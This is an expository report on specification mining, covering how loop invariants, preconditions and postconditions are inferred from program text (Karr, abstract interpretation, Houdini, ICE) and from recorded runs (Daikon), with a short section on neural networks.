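# Specification mining: inferring what programs do, and the attempts to do the same for neural networks

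## What a specification is and why people try to infer one

A specification is a precise statement about how a system behaves, such as "the result is never negative" or "a program that opens a file later closes it". Specification mining infers such statements automatically from the system's code or from records of its runs. Engineers use specifications to document code, test it and prove mathematically that it works, but they write few by hand, and a tool that infers them would save much of that labour. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) named the approach, although methods for inferring one kind of statement, the loop invariant, go back to the 1970s. Most of the research concerns ordinary software, but a smaller body of work tries to do the same for neural networks, whose behaviour nobody wrote down as code.

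### Conditions before, during and after a loop

Most of the vocabulary fits on one short program:

```
x := 0;  y := 0
while x < 100:
    x := x + 1
    y := y + 1
```

The program finishes with x and y both at 100. This is a postcondition, a condition on the state after the code has run. It usually depends on a precondition, a condition on the input. Whenever the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition must hold at the end. For the loop without its first line, one precondition that works is that x and y are both 0. If the loop starts with x = 7 and y = 3, it stops with y at 96. If both start at 250, the body never runs and they stay at 250. The broader precondition that x equals y and neither exceeds 100 also works, so even four lines of code have more than one correct specification.

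In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for this link, P {Q} R: if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare credited the treatment largely to Robert Floyd, who had worked with flowcharts where Hoare worked with program text. The notation leaves open whether Q finishes. A program that runs forever satisfies every postcondition in this sense, and a proof that the program stops is a separate job. (Here it is easy, since 100 − x shrinks on every pass and the loop ends when it reaches zero.)

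An invariant is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in a program. The loop head, for example, is the point just before the test "x < 100". There y takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100, so "y is at most 100" is an invariant. A machine could confirm this by running the loop to the end. If the limit were an input instead of 100, that method wouldn't work, because nobody could say in advance how many passes to check.

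Induction avoids this problem with two checks. The first is that the condition holds when execution first reaches the loop. The second is that if the condition holds and the loop test succeeds, the condition still holds after one more pass. A condition that passes both checks is an inductive invariant, and it holds after any number of passes.

"y is at most 100" passes the check on entry, because y is 0, but it fails the other check. Suppose x is 5 and y is 100. The condition holds, the loop test succeeds, and after one pass y is 101. No run of the program reaches that starting state, but the check covers every state the condition allows, including this one. So although the condition is true in every run, it cannot be proved inductive by itself.

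We can now add the condition "x equals y". It holds on entry, when both are 0, and each pass preserves it because both variables grow by 1. A pass runs only if x is below 100, so y, which equals x, is at most 99 before the pass and at most 100 after it. Both conditions therefore hold after every pass. When the loop ends, its test has failed, so x is at least 100, y is at most 100, and the two are equal. Both must then be 100, which proves the postcondition.

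Much of the difficulty in proving things about programs lies in finding the extra condition. *Understanding IC3*, Bradley's account of an algorithm that automates the search, works through a similar pair of loops. In the first, x and y start at 1, and each pass adds 1 to x and the old value of x to y. The condition "y is at least 1" is not inductive alone, because a pass from x = −1, y = 1 sets y to 0. Adding "x is at least 0", which can be proved by itself, rules out that state. In the second loop, each pass sets both variables to x + y, and the two conditions are inductive only together. A search that tests candidates one at a time and discards each one that fails can therefore discard both conditions, even though the pair would have worked.

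### What a verifier does, and what it lacks

A verifier is a tool that takes a program and a statement about it, and either proves the statement for all inputs in its scope, finds a counterexample, or gives up. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) notes that tests check a specification on finitely many inputs and checks built into the running program catch a violation only when one occurs, while a proof covers every possible input.

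The guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, shows how much the tool depends on what the programmer supplies. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code, and Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies them. A failed proof can mean that the code and the specification disagree, that the prover was too weak to find a proof, or that the programmer left out a condition the proof needed, as with "y is at most 100". It can be hard to tell which of these happened.

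An omission in one method's specification also limits what can be proved about the methods that call it. When one method calls another, Dafny relies only on the called method's stated conditions and ignores its body. The guide's example is an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. If the method is called with 3, Dafny can prove that the result is not negative but cannot prove that it is 3, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same postcondition. Ignoring the body keeps the verifier fast, but it means that every method needs a specification strong enough for all its callers.

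A few properties, such as never dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array, don't have to be written down, and a tool that checks them is useful for every program in the language. Ammons and colleagues contrasted these with properties specific to one program, which are hard to write because few people understand the program's inner workings, and which benefit only that program. They also noted that programmers had long been reluctant to write formal specifications at all.

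The effort that full verification takes helps explain the reluctance. In CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The same article notes that annotations such as loop invariants require a knowledge of logic that most developers have never needed to learn.

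Surveys of real code show that programmers do write some specifications. The surveys count contracts, a looser term for preconditions, postconditions and similar conditions that programmers put in the code, mostly for the running program to check. *Contracts in the Wild* (Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues, 2017) examined 176 popular Java projects and found fewer contracts than expected, with large differences between projects. It also reported that tools for proving contracts before a program runs were not widely used. *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications* (Ferreira, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,390 Android apps. Of the 1,767 written in Java, 1,227 contained at least one contract in the form of an annotation, a short label such as "not null" on an argument or a result. Annotations made up 85% of the contracts across the latest versions of all the apps.

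By contrast, Estler and colleagues (2012), in *Contracts in Practice*, found contracts on more than a third of program elements in most of the 21 projects they studied, and preconditions about as often as postconditions. They chose those projects because they used contracts, so the figure shows what a committed team can do but little about the average team. The surveys are reasonably consistent with each other if developers write specifications when a single word is enough, as with "not null". But a verifier needs conditions like "x equals y", which are very different.

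If proofs were easier to produce, the shortage of specifications would be more visible. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects language models to bring formal verification into the mainstream. He reasons that a wrong proof does no harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. No such checker exists for the specification itself. Lahiri calls the lack of specifications a key bottleneck, since verification tools go unused without them, and argues that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is right.

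### Program text and recorded runs

A miner is a program that takes code or traces and returns candidate specifications. A trace is a record of one run. It may hold the values of variables. For the loop above, a trace taken at the loop head has 101 rows, from (0, 0) to (100, 100), and a miner could infer both "x equals y" and "y is at most 100" directly from them. A trace may instead hold the sequence of operations that the program performed. Ammons and colleagues give an example of fourteen calls from a small network server. The server creates a socket (an endpoint for network connections), binds it to an address, listens, accepts a connection, reads and writes, closes the connection, accepts and serves another, and finally closes the original socket.

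A program's text covers every run the program could make, which is what a proof requires. But it also contains paths that no real run can follow, and correct paths look just like faulty ones. A trace contains only what happened, and only in the runs that somebody thought to record. If we replace the 100 in the loop with an input n and record runs with n at 10, 20 and 30, every row of every trace satisfies "y is at most 30", but a run with n at 40 will violate it. Tools such as Daikon, which infer conditions from recorded values, therefore return only likely invariants, which held in every recorded run but have not been proved.

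### What a system does and what it should do

A mined statement may describe what the system does or what the system should do, and the same statement can be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

In an example from Lahiri, a user asks a language model for code that removes duplicates from a list of integers. The typical answer keeps one copy of each number, so it turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. A miner that analyzed runs of this code might report that every number in the input appears exactly once in the output. That statement correctly describes the code, and a verifier could prove it. But if the user wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, and expected [1, 3, 4], the statement is false as a requirement. More runs or a better proof would not reveal the mistake, because neither contains information about what the user wanted. Hoare wrote in 1969 that nothing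 about a program matters more than whether it does what its user intended.

The network server shows the opposite case. Its code contains a rarely used early exit that leaves the socket open, so "The server closes every socket it creates" is false as a description of the program. But the statement held in the recorded run, and it is the correct requirement. A verifier that checked it along every path would find the bug. Ammons and colleagues built their method on this possibility. They assumed that what a working system usually does is what it should do, which may be called the common-behaviour assumption.

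The distinction between what is true of a program and what someone intended matters more for some uses than others. A proof about the loop can use "x equals y" as long as the statement is true and inductive, even if nobody intended it. But if someone plans to use a mined statement as a requirement and call each violation a bug, a person has to decide whether the statement expresses what the system is for.

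### Neural networks

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers that turns one list of numbers into another, with each layer's output serving as the next layer's input. Each layer is made of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds its own constant, called the bias. In the networks most relevant to this report, the neuron then applies a function called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons in the last layer often output the sum unchanged. The weights and biases determine what the network computes. In practice, a training algorithm sets them by running the network on many examples with known answers and adjusting them little by little to bring the outputs closer to those answers.

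*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two small networks. Both take two numbers, a and b, and have three ReLU neurons followed by one output neuron. In the first network, the neurons compute a − b, b and −b before ReLU, and the output neuron adds the first two results and subtracts the third. Simple algebra shows that the output is always the larger of a and b. The second network has weights like those that training produces, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These three runs suggest that it computes the larger input to within 0.25, but for 100 and 0 it returns 107.9. Whether that is an error depends on what the network is required to do, and trained networks seldom come with a written requirement.

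## Deriving invariants from the program's text

For ordinary programs, the oldest way to find an invariant is to analyze the code without running it. In the early 1970s, anyone proving something about a loop had to supply the invariant by hand. Wegbreit, in *The synthesis of loop predicates* (1974), called this tedious and error-prone and looked for ways to mechanize it. Katz and Manna, in *A Heuristic Approach to Program Verification* (1973), had already described two approaches. A top-down method starts from the conditions at the loop's entrance and exits, including the postcondition someone wants to prove, and looks for an invariant that connects them. A bottom-up method derives the invariant from the statements of the loop.

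### The heuristics of the 1970s

A loop with one variable, which holds whole numbers, is enough to show most of the methods:

```
x := 0
while x < 100:
    x := x + 1
```

Suppose the postcondition to prove is that x is 100 at the end. German and Wegbreit (1975), in *A synthesizer of inductive assertions*, described a prototype called Vista. One of its top-down techniques combined the postcondition with the loop's exit condition. Here the loop ends only when x is at least 100, so any invariant that proves the postcondition must guarantee that if x is at least 100, then x is 100, which means that x is at most 100. This condition holds on entry, and a pass runs only when x is 99 or less, so it also holds after every pass. The first guess is therefore an inductive invariant that proves the postcondition.

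The same technique gets stuck on the loop in which y grows along with x. To prove that y is 100 at the end, it proposes "if x is at least 100, then y is 100". This holds on entry, but a pass through the loop from x = 99, y = 7 makes it false. The method must therefore add "if x is 99, then y is 99", which in turn requires "if x is 98, then y is 98", and so on. A person soon sees that x equals y, but a program needs a rule for getting from the instances to the general statement, and no single rule works for every loop. Vista could generate a useful class of invariants from the source code alone. For a larger class, the programmer had to supply part of the invariant, which Vista then tried to complete.

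Wegbreit's bottom-up methods evaluated the program on a "weak interpretation", a coarse substitute for the real values. For example, an analysis might record only whether a number is negative, zero or positive. If x starts at zero and the program only adds 1 to it, the analysis can infer without a postcondition that x is never negative, because adding 1 to zero or to a positive number gives a positive number.

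Katz and Manna pointed out in *Logical analysis of programs* (1976) that invariants describing what a program actually does have another advantage, because they can show that the program is wrong as well as that it is right. Suppose the programmer typed x + 3 instead of x + 1. A bottom-up method might find that x is always a multiple of 3 and at most 102. At the end x is also at least 100, so it must be 102, which proves that the program doesn't reach the intended value of 100. A top-down method would look for an invariant that proves x is 100, and no such invariant exists.

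### Equations between variables

*Affine Relationships Among Variables of a Program* (Karr, 1976) works bottom-up and looks only for linear equations between variables, such as x − y = 0 or y = 2x + 3. Karr wanted these equations for compilers. The compiler for the ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer, rearranged nested loops so that their iterations could run at the same time. To do this, it needed the relationship between the limits of an inner loop and the counters of the outer ones.

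The restriction allows the search to be done geometrically. With two variables, each state of the program is a point in the plane, and the states that satisfy a set of these equations form a point, a line or the whole plane, or the empty set if the equations contradict each other. The two-variable loop starts at (0, 0), and one pass leads to (1, 1). Both states can occur at the loop head, so Karr's method keeps the smallest of these shapes that contains both, which is the line x = y. Another pass moves every point on this line to another point on it, so the line stays the same and the method stops. It has computed the condition that a person had to find when using the top-down technique.

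The analysis always stops, because each change at a given place in the program raises the dimension of the shape there, for example from a point to a line, and the dimension can't exceed the number of variables.

The shapes are too crude to capture some facts, though. If one branch of a program sets x to 1 and y to 5, and the other sets them to 2 and 7, the method keeps y = 2x + 3 but loses the fact that x is either 1 or 2. It also can't use the test "x < 100", because that is not an equation, so it cannot conclude that x is exactly 100 when the loop stops. If the programmer had written "x ≠ 100" instead, the loop would end only when x = 100, which together with x = y would give the full postcondition.

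### Intervals, widening and narrowing

In 1973 Radhia Cousot attended a summer school where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants. She thought a machine could calculate them instead. Her collaborator Patrick Cousot recounts in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (2024) that she began with intervals, which record the lowest and highest value a variable can have. The approach grew into a general theory called abstract interpretation, whose best-known statement is the Cousots' 1977 paper. An abstract interpreter executes the program on descriptions of sets of states, such as "x is between 0 and 5". The description at each step must include every state a real run could reach, and may also include states that no run reaches.

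For the one-variable loop, the interval at the loop head starts as 0 to 0. The test succeeds and the body turns 0 into 1, so the variable can now be 0 or 1 at the loop head, and the interval grows to 0 to 1. The next pass extends it to 0 to 2. After a hundred passes the interval would reach 0 to 100 and stop growing. But if the limit were a billion, the analysis would need a billion passes, and it would never finish for a loop that counts upwards forever.

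Cousot writes that they tried several mathematical remedies with moderate success before they found widening. Widening compares two successive intervals and, if a bound is still moving, sets it to infinity. Here the lower bound stayed at 0 and the upper bound moved from 1 to 2, so the interval becomes "0 or more". The analysis then makes one more pass to check this interval. The loop test admits the values 0 to 99, and the body turns these into 1 to 100, which the interval already contains. So "x is at least 0" is an inductive invariant, but it is too weak for the goal because it allows x to end at any value from 100 upwards.

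The pass that confirmed the invariant can also be used to tighten it. At the loop head, x is 0 if execution has just arrived there, or between 1 and 100 if it has just completed a pass. The interval can therefore shrink to 0 through 100. When the loop ends, x is also at least 100, so it must be exactly 100. In other programs the shrinking can also go on for a very long time, so the Cousots added a second operation, narrowing, which forces it to stop after finitely many steps. Stopping early is safe because every interval in the sequence contains all the values x can have.

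According to Cousot, the earlier methods, including Wegbreit's and Karr's, all lacked widening, so they could not handle intervals. The Cousots also proved their analysis correct. They took proof seriously after finding errors in earlier papers, such as a wrong rule for computing with signs.

Widening can lose a bound permanently. Suppose the loop's test is "x ≠ 100" and widening has produced the interval "0 or more". An interval can't leave out one number in its middle, so the test doesn't narrow it. The loop body then produces "1 or more", and the analysis never recovers the upper bound. It still finds that x is 100 at the end, because the loop exits only when x is 100, but it can't show that x stays at or below 100 while the loop is running.

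Intervals also treat each variable separately. In the two-variable loop no test limits y, so y stays at "0 or more" however long the analysis runs, and nothing connects it to x. *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program* (Cousot and Halbwachs, 1978) extended the method to linear inequalities between several variables. In the plane, such inequalities describe a region with straight edges, called a polyhedron. For the two-variable loop, the region grows from the point (0, 0) to a line segment ending at (1, 1), then (2, 2). Widening drops the upper limit because it keeps moving, but retains x = y and x ≥ 0. One more pass through the test "x < 100" restores the upper limit of 100. The analysis thus proves, without any hint from a person, that both variables equal 100 when the loop ends.

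The computing resources these calculations need grow with the number of variables, exponentially in the worst case. Later researchers therefore developed intermediate forms, such as limits on the difference between two variables, which need fewer resources and would be enough to express "x equals y".

Even with more variables and sharper inequalities, an analysis still misses some properties. Insertion sort, for instance, sorts an array by moving each item left until it is in place. A polyhedral analysis bounds the two position counters tightly enough to prove that the program never reads or writes outside the array. It does not find that the array ends up sorted, because the polyhedra describe only the counters and not the array's contents.

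### Guessing candidates and eliminating them

The methods so far compute an invariant step by step. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes a tool that instead starts with a long list of guesses and uses a verifier, ESC/Java, to remove the wrong ones. ESC/Java checked Java programs one method at a time, relying on preconditions, postconditions and similar conditions written by the programmer. In Flanagan and Leino's experience, programmers' reluctance to write these conditions was the main obstacle to ESC/Java's adoption. Houdini added all its guesses to the program, ran ESC/Java, deleted every guess that ESC/Java refuted, and repeated this until ESC/Java refuted no more.

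Houdini guessed conditions on methods and object fields, but the same procedure works at a loop head. Suppose the candidates for the one-variable loop are "x is at least 0", "x is at most 100", "x is at most 99" and "x is 0". All four hold on entry. To check a pass through the loop, the verifier assumes all four, so x is 0 before the pass and 1 after it. Only "x is 0" fails, and the verifier drops it. The other three allow x to be from 0 to 99. A pass from 99 leads to 100, so "x is at most 99" fails too. In the third round, x is still from 0 to 99 when the body runs, and from 1 to 100 afterwards. Both remaining candidates hold, and together with the loop's exit condition they prove that x is 100 when the loop ends.

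One round of checking is not enough. "x is at most 99" survived the first round because that round assumed the false candidate "x is 0", which excluded the states where "x is at most 99" fails. The number of rounds is at most one more than the number of candidates, since every round but the last removes at least one candidate.

If a group of candidates on the list is inductive as a group, Houdini keeps all of it, even when its members are inductive only together. As long as the whole group is on the list, the verifier assumes all of it, possibly along with other candidates, so every member still holds after a pass. No member can be the first to fail, and the whole group survives to the end. The remaining candidates therefore form the unique largest inductive set that the list contains. In practice, "inductive" means inductive as far as the verifier can tell, because a real verifier sometimes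 fails to prove a true condition.

However, the partner has to be on the list. For the two-variable loop, the verifier keeps both "x equals y" and "y is at most 100" if both are on the list. If the list instead has "x is at least 0", "x is at most 100" and "y is at most 100", the verifier removes "y is at most 100", which is true in every run but not inductive without "x equals y". The remaining two prove only that x ends at 100.

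Houdini built its list of guesses from templates. It compared each whole-number field with other fields and with constants such as −1, 0 and 1, using all six comparison operators. For each reference to an object, it included the guess that the reference was not null, meaning that it pointed to an object. Some guesses contradicted each other, such as "below 0" and "at least 0", but this did no harm because Houdini always removed at least one of them. For every method, it also included the precondition "false", which no call can satisfy. If that guess remained at the end, nothing in the program called the method. In the largest program that Flanagan and Leino analyzed, it remained for 17% of 780 methods.

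They measured Houdini's benefit by counting the warnings that ESC/Java gave about possible errors before and after Houdini had added its conditions:

| Program | Lines of code | Checks | Warnings before | Warnings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java2Html | 500 | 184 | 56 | 11 |
| WebSampler | 2,000 | 752 | 252 | 41 |
| PachyClient | 11,000 | 3,492 | 1,250 | 545 |
| Cobalt | 36,000 | 21,511 | 3,615 | 774 |

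The reduction is large, but most of the remaining warnings were false alarms in every program that people inspected closely except Java2Html. There, seven of the eleven warnings were of a kind that Houdini could not resolve, and the other four were real errors. On Cobalt, inspecting a hundred warnings took nine hours and turned up three errors. The Cobalt figures also rest on optimistic guesses about library code that Houdini could not analyze, such as that a library method never returns null, and these guesses can hide real errors. With pessimistic assumptions, 2,037 warnings remained instead of 774.

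For Cobalt, Houdini generated 25,703 candidates, and 31% of them survived. That figure overstates how many were useful, since it includes conditions that hold in every Java program (such as "the length of this array is at least −1") and others that follow from a stronger one. The run took 62 hours, but Flanagan and Leino wanted it to finish overnight. One speedup they prototyped was to run the program first and discard every candidate that a run violated, which left far fewer for the verifier to refute.

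They also found, to their surprise, that the most useful part of Houdini's display was the list of refuted candidates with the reason for each refutation. When a warning appeared, users usually wanted to know why Houdini had not inferred the condition that would have prevented it. The reason could lie several methods away, because refuting one candidate often led Houdini to refute others that depended on it. In *ExplainHoudini*, Lahiri and Vanegue (2010) later developed a way to trace each refutation back through the other candidates. They intended it for old programs with thousands of procedures, where following the chain by hand would be hard.

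### Learning from failed proofs

Houdini also can't combine its candidates with "or". Flanagan and Leino give the example of a method that replaces an item in a list, or adds one at the end, and returns the old item if there was one. Its postcondition is that either the position was the end of the list or the result is not null. Each half could be one of Houdini's candidates, but neither always holds on its own, so Houdini would discard both.

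*ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014) drops the fixed list of candidate invariants. A learning algorithm proposes a complete invariant, and the verifier, called the teacher, checks it. If a check fails, the teacher returns concrete states that show what went wrong, and the algorithm proposes another invariant that fits all the states received so far. These states come from failed proofs, so the method doesn't require running the program.

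The teacher checks each proposed invariant for three failures, and *ICE-DT* (Neider, Garg and Madhusudan, 2015) sets out the response to each. If the proposal excludes a state in which the loop can start, the teacher returns that state as a positive example, which the invariant must include. If the proposal includes a state in which the loop has ended and the postcondition is false, the teacher returns that state as a negative example, which the invariant must exclude. The third failure is a pass through the loop that leads from a state inside the proposal to a state outside it. In this case, it isn't clear whether the invariant should exclude the first state or include the second.

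Both cases occur in the two-variable loop. If the learner proposes "x equals y, and both are at most 60", one pass through the loop leads from (60, 60) to (61, 61). The program reaches both states, so the invariant must grow to include the second. If the learner proposes "x and y are at most 100", one pass leads from (5, 100) to (6, 101). No run reaches either state, so the invariant must shrink to exclude the first.

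A teacher that could give only positive and negative examples would have to guess, and a wrong guess would leave no invariant that satisfies all the examples. If it marked (60, 60) as negative, the invariant would have to exclude a state that the program reaches. If it marked (6, 101) as positive, the invariant would also have to include every state that follows from it, up to (100, 195), where the loop ends with the wrong value of y. Garg and colleagues solve this with the implication example, a pair of states where the invariant must include the second if it includes the first. The teacher doesn't have to label either state, and the learner can decide later, based on other examples, whether to exclude the first or include both. ICE stands for implication counterexamples. The framework also allows learners that are guaranteed to converge on an invariant.

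Because the learner receives only examples, researchers can adapt ordinary machine-learning methods. *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, by Garg, Neider and colleagues, uses decision trees, which sort states through a series of simple tests such as "is x at most 100?". The method chooses each test using a statistical measure modified to account for the implications, and it favours small trees. A tree can accept states along several branches, so it can express "or", which Houdini cannot.

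### Why no method succeeds on every program

No method can find a sufficient invariant for every program and postcondition that have one. If a method could, we could give it any program with the postcondition "false", which no final state satisfies. A sufficient invariant then exists exactly when the program never finishes. We could run the program and the method side by side until either the program finished or the method returned an invariant proving that it never would. This would tell us whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025), a study of language models at this task, starts from the same limit, that finding loop invariants is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm solves every case.

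Every method therefore has to give something up. Abstract interpretation always stops and returns a true invariant, but that invariant may be too weak to prove the goal. Flanagan and Leino note that Houdini can be seen as an abstract interpretation whose only descriptions are the subsets of its candidate list. Because the list is finite, the analysis stops without widening, but it can't find any condition outside the list. An ICE learner can search an unlimited range of conditions, but may run forever if none of them is sufficient.

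Sources disagree about how well methods that rely on a finite list of conditions scale. Cousot, defending his own invention, holds that the alternatives to widening, including finite sets of conditions and help from the user, hardly scale to programs with tens of millions of lines. Lahiri and Vanegue call Houdini simple yet scalable. Both claims may be right, since Houdini's thousands of procedures are far less code than tens of millions of lines.

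The methods also differ in what they need as input. Karr's equations, abstract interpretation and Houdini need only the code, so they can describe a program that nobody has specified, but they describe what it actually does, including its bugs. ICE needs a postcondition because it gets its negative examples from there. It can therefore help to prove a specification that someone has already written, but it can't supply a missing one.

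## Inferring likely invariants from recorded runs

Unlike those methods, Daikon requires running the program, because it works from traces of variable values. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues introduced it in 1999 and described it at greater length in 2001, both times under the title *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. They wanted to help programmers who change existing code, because such changes can easily break an undocumented condition that the code relies on.

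### How Daikon works

Daikon first instruments the program by inserting code that writes the values of all available variables to a file whenever execution enters or leaves a procedure. It can also do this at loop heads. The user then runs the program on a set of test inputs, called the test suite. Each visit to an instrumented point adds a row of values to the trace for that point, and Daikon analyzes each point separately.

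Daikon next adds columns for quantities that may matter even if the program never stores them. From an array, it derives the length, the sum, and the smallest and largest elements. From an array and a number i, it derives the element at position i and the part of the array before it.

Daikon fills each of its templates with every variable, pair or triple that fits it. The templates for a single number x include "x is always a", "x lies between a and b", "x is never 0" and "x leaves remainder a when divided by b". Those for two numbers include comparisons such as x < y and the equation y = ax + b. Those for three include the equation z = ax + by + c and functions such as "z is the larger of x and y". Arrays have their own templates, such as "the elements never decrease".

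Daikon computes the constants in its templates from the data. In the trace of the two-variable loop, the first two rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1), fit y = ax + b only if a is 1 and b is 0, and the other 99 rows fit the same equation. Daikon drops a candidate at the first row that violates it, so it drops "x is always 0" at the second row. It drops most false candidates this quickly, and only those that hold throughout the trace have to be checked against every row.

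Finally, Daikon removes any remaining conditions that follow from others, relate variables with no real connection in the code, or could easily be coincidences. The rest are the likely invariants. Ernst (2000), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants*, describes the search as complete for the conditions it checks, although a later run may still violate any of them.

### Facts about the code and facts about the tests

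Ernst and colleagues illustrate the method with a small C function called inc. It adds an amount y to a stored number and returns the new value. These are the first four rows of its trace, without the memory addresses:

| Stored number before | y | Stored number after | Returned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

"The returned value equals the stored number" holds in every row, and the code confirms that it is a true postcondition. "y is 1" also holds in every row, but only because every recorded call passed 1. For the same reason, every row satisfies "the new number is the old number plus 1", which looks like a description of what inc does.

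A single call that adds 5 to 6 would eliminate both false conditions. It would also vary the data enough to determine the constants in the template z = ax + by + c, so Daikon could then find that the new number is the old number plus y.

The condition "y is 1" can still be useful. If the trace comes from a larger program that uses inc, the condition shows that the program uses it only to count up by one. Ernst calls such facts usage properties, as opposed to functional invariants, which hold however other code uses the function.

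### A textbook program with a known specification

It is hard to judge a miner's output when nobody knows the right answer. Ernst and colleagues therefore began with programs from *The Science of Programming*, a 1981 textbook in which David Gries derives programs from written specifications. One of them adds up the first n elements of an array b:

```
i := 0;  s := 0
while i ≠ n:
    s := s + b[i]
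    i := i + 1
```

Gries's precondition is that n is at least 0, and his postcondition is that s is the sum of the array's n elements. His loop invariant is that i is between 0 and n and that s is the sum of the first i elements. Ernst and colleagues ran the program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements, with each element between −100 and 100. Daikon recovered Gries's conditions, although "n is at least 0" appeared only in the stronger form "n is between 7 and 13". It also recovered all the other conditions that Gries stated formally in two chapters of the book.

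Daikon reported one important condition that Gries had left out, that n equals the length of the array. The program needs an upper limit on n, because with a larger n it would read past the end of the array. A smaller n would do no harm, since the program would then add up part of the array. Daikon reported equality because the tests always used the whole array, as Gries evidently intended. It also reported that n is between 7 and 13, because that too was true in every test. A person who knew the program's purpose had to tell the intended condition from the accidental one, because the trace doesn't distinguish them.

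Ernst and colleagues then ran the same program on 100 other arrays. The average length and the average element were meant to stay the same, but lengths and elements now came from exponential distributions, which occasionally produce much larger values. The output changed considerably:

| Reported condition | First set of arrays | Second set of arrays |
|---|---|---|
| Array length, at entry and exit | 7 to 13 | at least 0 |
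| Elements, at entry and exit | at least −100 | nothing reported |
| Elements, at the loop head | −100 to 100 | −6,005 to 7,680 |
| Sum of the array, at the loop head | −556 to 539 | −15,006 to 21,144 |
| First element, at the loop head | never 0 | nothing reported |

With the second set, Daikon reported only Gries's conditions at entry and exit, the missing condition about the length, and a few other true conditions, such as that the program leaves the array unchanged. The limits on the elements, −100 and 100, disappeared only because the tests were different. In larger test suites of the first kind, Daikon always reported both limits, because the extra data made them look better established.

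### Ruling out coincidence

The program never changes the array, so its first element is the same at the entry and at the loop head. But because of its filter for coincidences, Daikon reported at the loop head, and not at the entry, that this element is never 0.

Suppose a variable is equally likely to take any of r values, including 0. One sample is nonzero with probability 1 − 1/r, so n independent samples are all nonzero with probability (1 − 1/r)ⁿ. Daikon reports that the variable is never 0 only if this probability is below a limit, which Ernst and colleagues set at 0.01.

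In the first set of arrays, the first element ranged from −99 to 96, so r is 196. At the entry there was one sample per array, so n is 100 and the probability of never seeing 0 by chance is (195/196)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.60. All 100 samples could easily be nonzero by chance, so Daikon leaves the condition out. Execution reached the loop head 1,107 times, which lowers the probability to (195/196)¹¹⁰⁷, or about 0.003, so the condition passes there.

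But those 1,107 samples are not independent. They repeat the same 100 first elements, once for each visit to the loop head. Ernst and colleagues later changed Daikon so that a value counts only once until the program assigns the variable again. The superfluous loop conditions then disappeared.

The probability only helps decide whether a condition is worth showing to a programmer, and doesn't measure how likely the condition is to hold for all inputs. A limit of 0.01 is lenient even for deciding what to show, because about 10,000 of a million candidates that hold by coincidence could pass. Ernst and colleagues chose this limit partly to show what spurious conditions look like, and they recommend a much lower one for real use.

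No limit would help with "y is 1" in the trace of inc. If a thousand calls all pass 1, the pattern is not a coincidence, but it comes from the tests rather than from inc.

### Likely invariants in an undocumented program

In a more realistic trial, two programmers added a feature to a 563-line C program called replace, which searches text for a pattern and substitutes other text. The program had no comments. Ernst and colleagues gave the programmers Daikon's output from 100 of the 5,542 tests that came with it.

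The programmers expected one position in the stored pattern always to be smaller than another when a certain procedure started, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They checked the recorded cases in which the two were equal and found that long patterns ran past the end of a 100-element array. Apparently nobody had noticed this bug despite the thousands of tests. Daikon also reported that two procedures had run equally often, which showed that one branch of the code never ran in the 100 tests.

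Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that careful reading and ordinary debugging could have uncovered all of this. The trial had two programmers and no comparison group, so it can't show how much time Daikon saved. It does show that programmers can learn as much from a condition Daikon doesn't report as from one it does.

They also used replace to measure Daikon's running time. Because some templates take three variables, the number of candidates grows with the cube of the number of variables at a point. An average point in replace had 71 variables, 65 of them derived. Of the 71, 52 were single numbers, which form 22,100 groups of three. But most candidates fail within a few rows, so the running time grew more slowly than the number of candidates. Ernst and colleagues call the growth roughly quadratic, but in the line they fitted to their measurements, five times as many variables took about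 eight times as long, whereas quadratic growth would mean 25 times.

Inference time also grows in proportion to the number of program points. For most points it also grew in proportion to the number of tests, but the rate differed from point to point and the researchers found no way to predict it. An average point took 220 seconds with 1,000 tests and 540 seconds with 3,000, on a 450 MHz computer running a prototype they had not yet seriously optimized.

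The inferred invariants stabilized as the number of tests grew. Adding tests seemed to help most between 500 and 1,000 tests, and many of the later differences were trivial. For example, the reported range of an index into a 100-element array went from 0–92 with 1,000 tests to 0–99 with 3,000.

The kind of test mattered too. Few purely random inputs were valid patterns for replace, so large parts of the program hardly ran. Inputs generated from a grammar, a set of rules describing valid input, gave results much closer to those from the handmade tests. Ernst adds that a test suite that runs each statement as few times as possible may be efficient for other purposes, but it gives Daikon too little data to generalize from.

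### Proving likely invariants afterwards

A verifier can check whether a likely invariant holds beyond the recorded runs. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, connected Daikon to ESC/Java, the checker that Houdini also uses. Their system inserts Daikon's likely invariants into the program, and ESC/Java then tries to prove that they hold and that the program has no errors such as reading outside an array.

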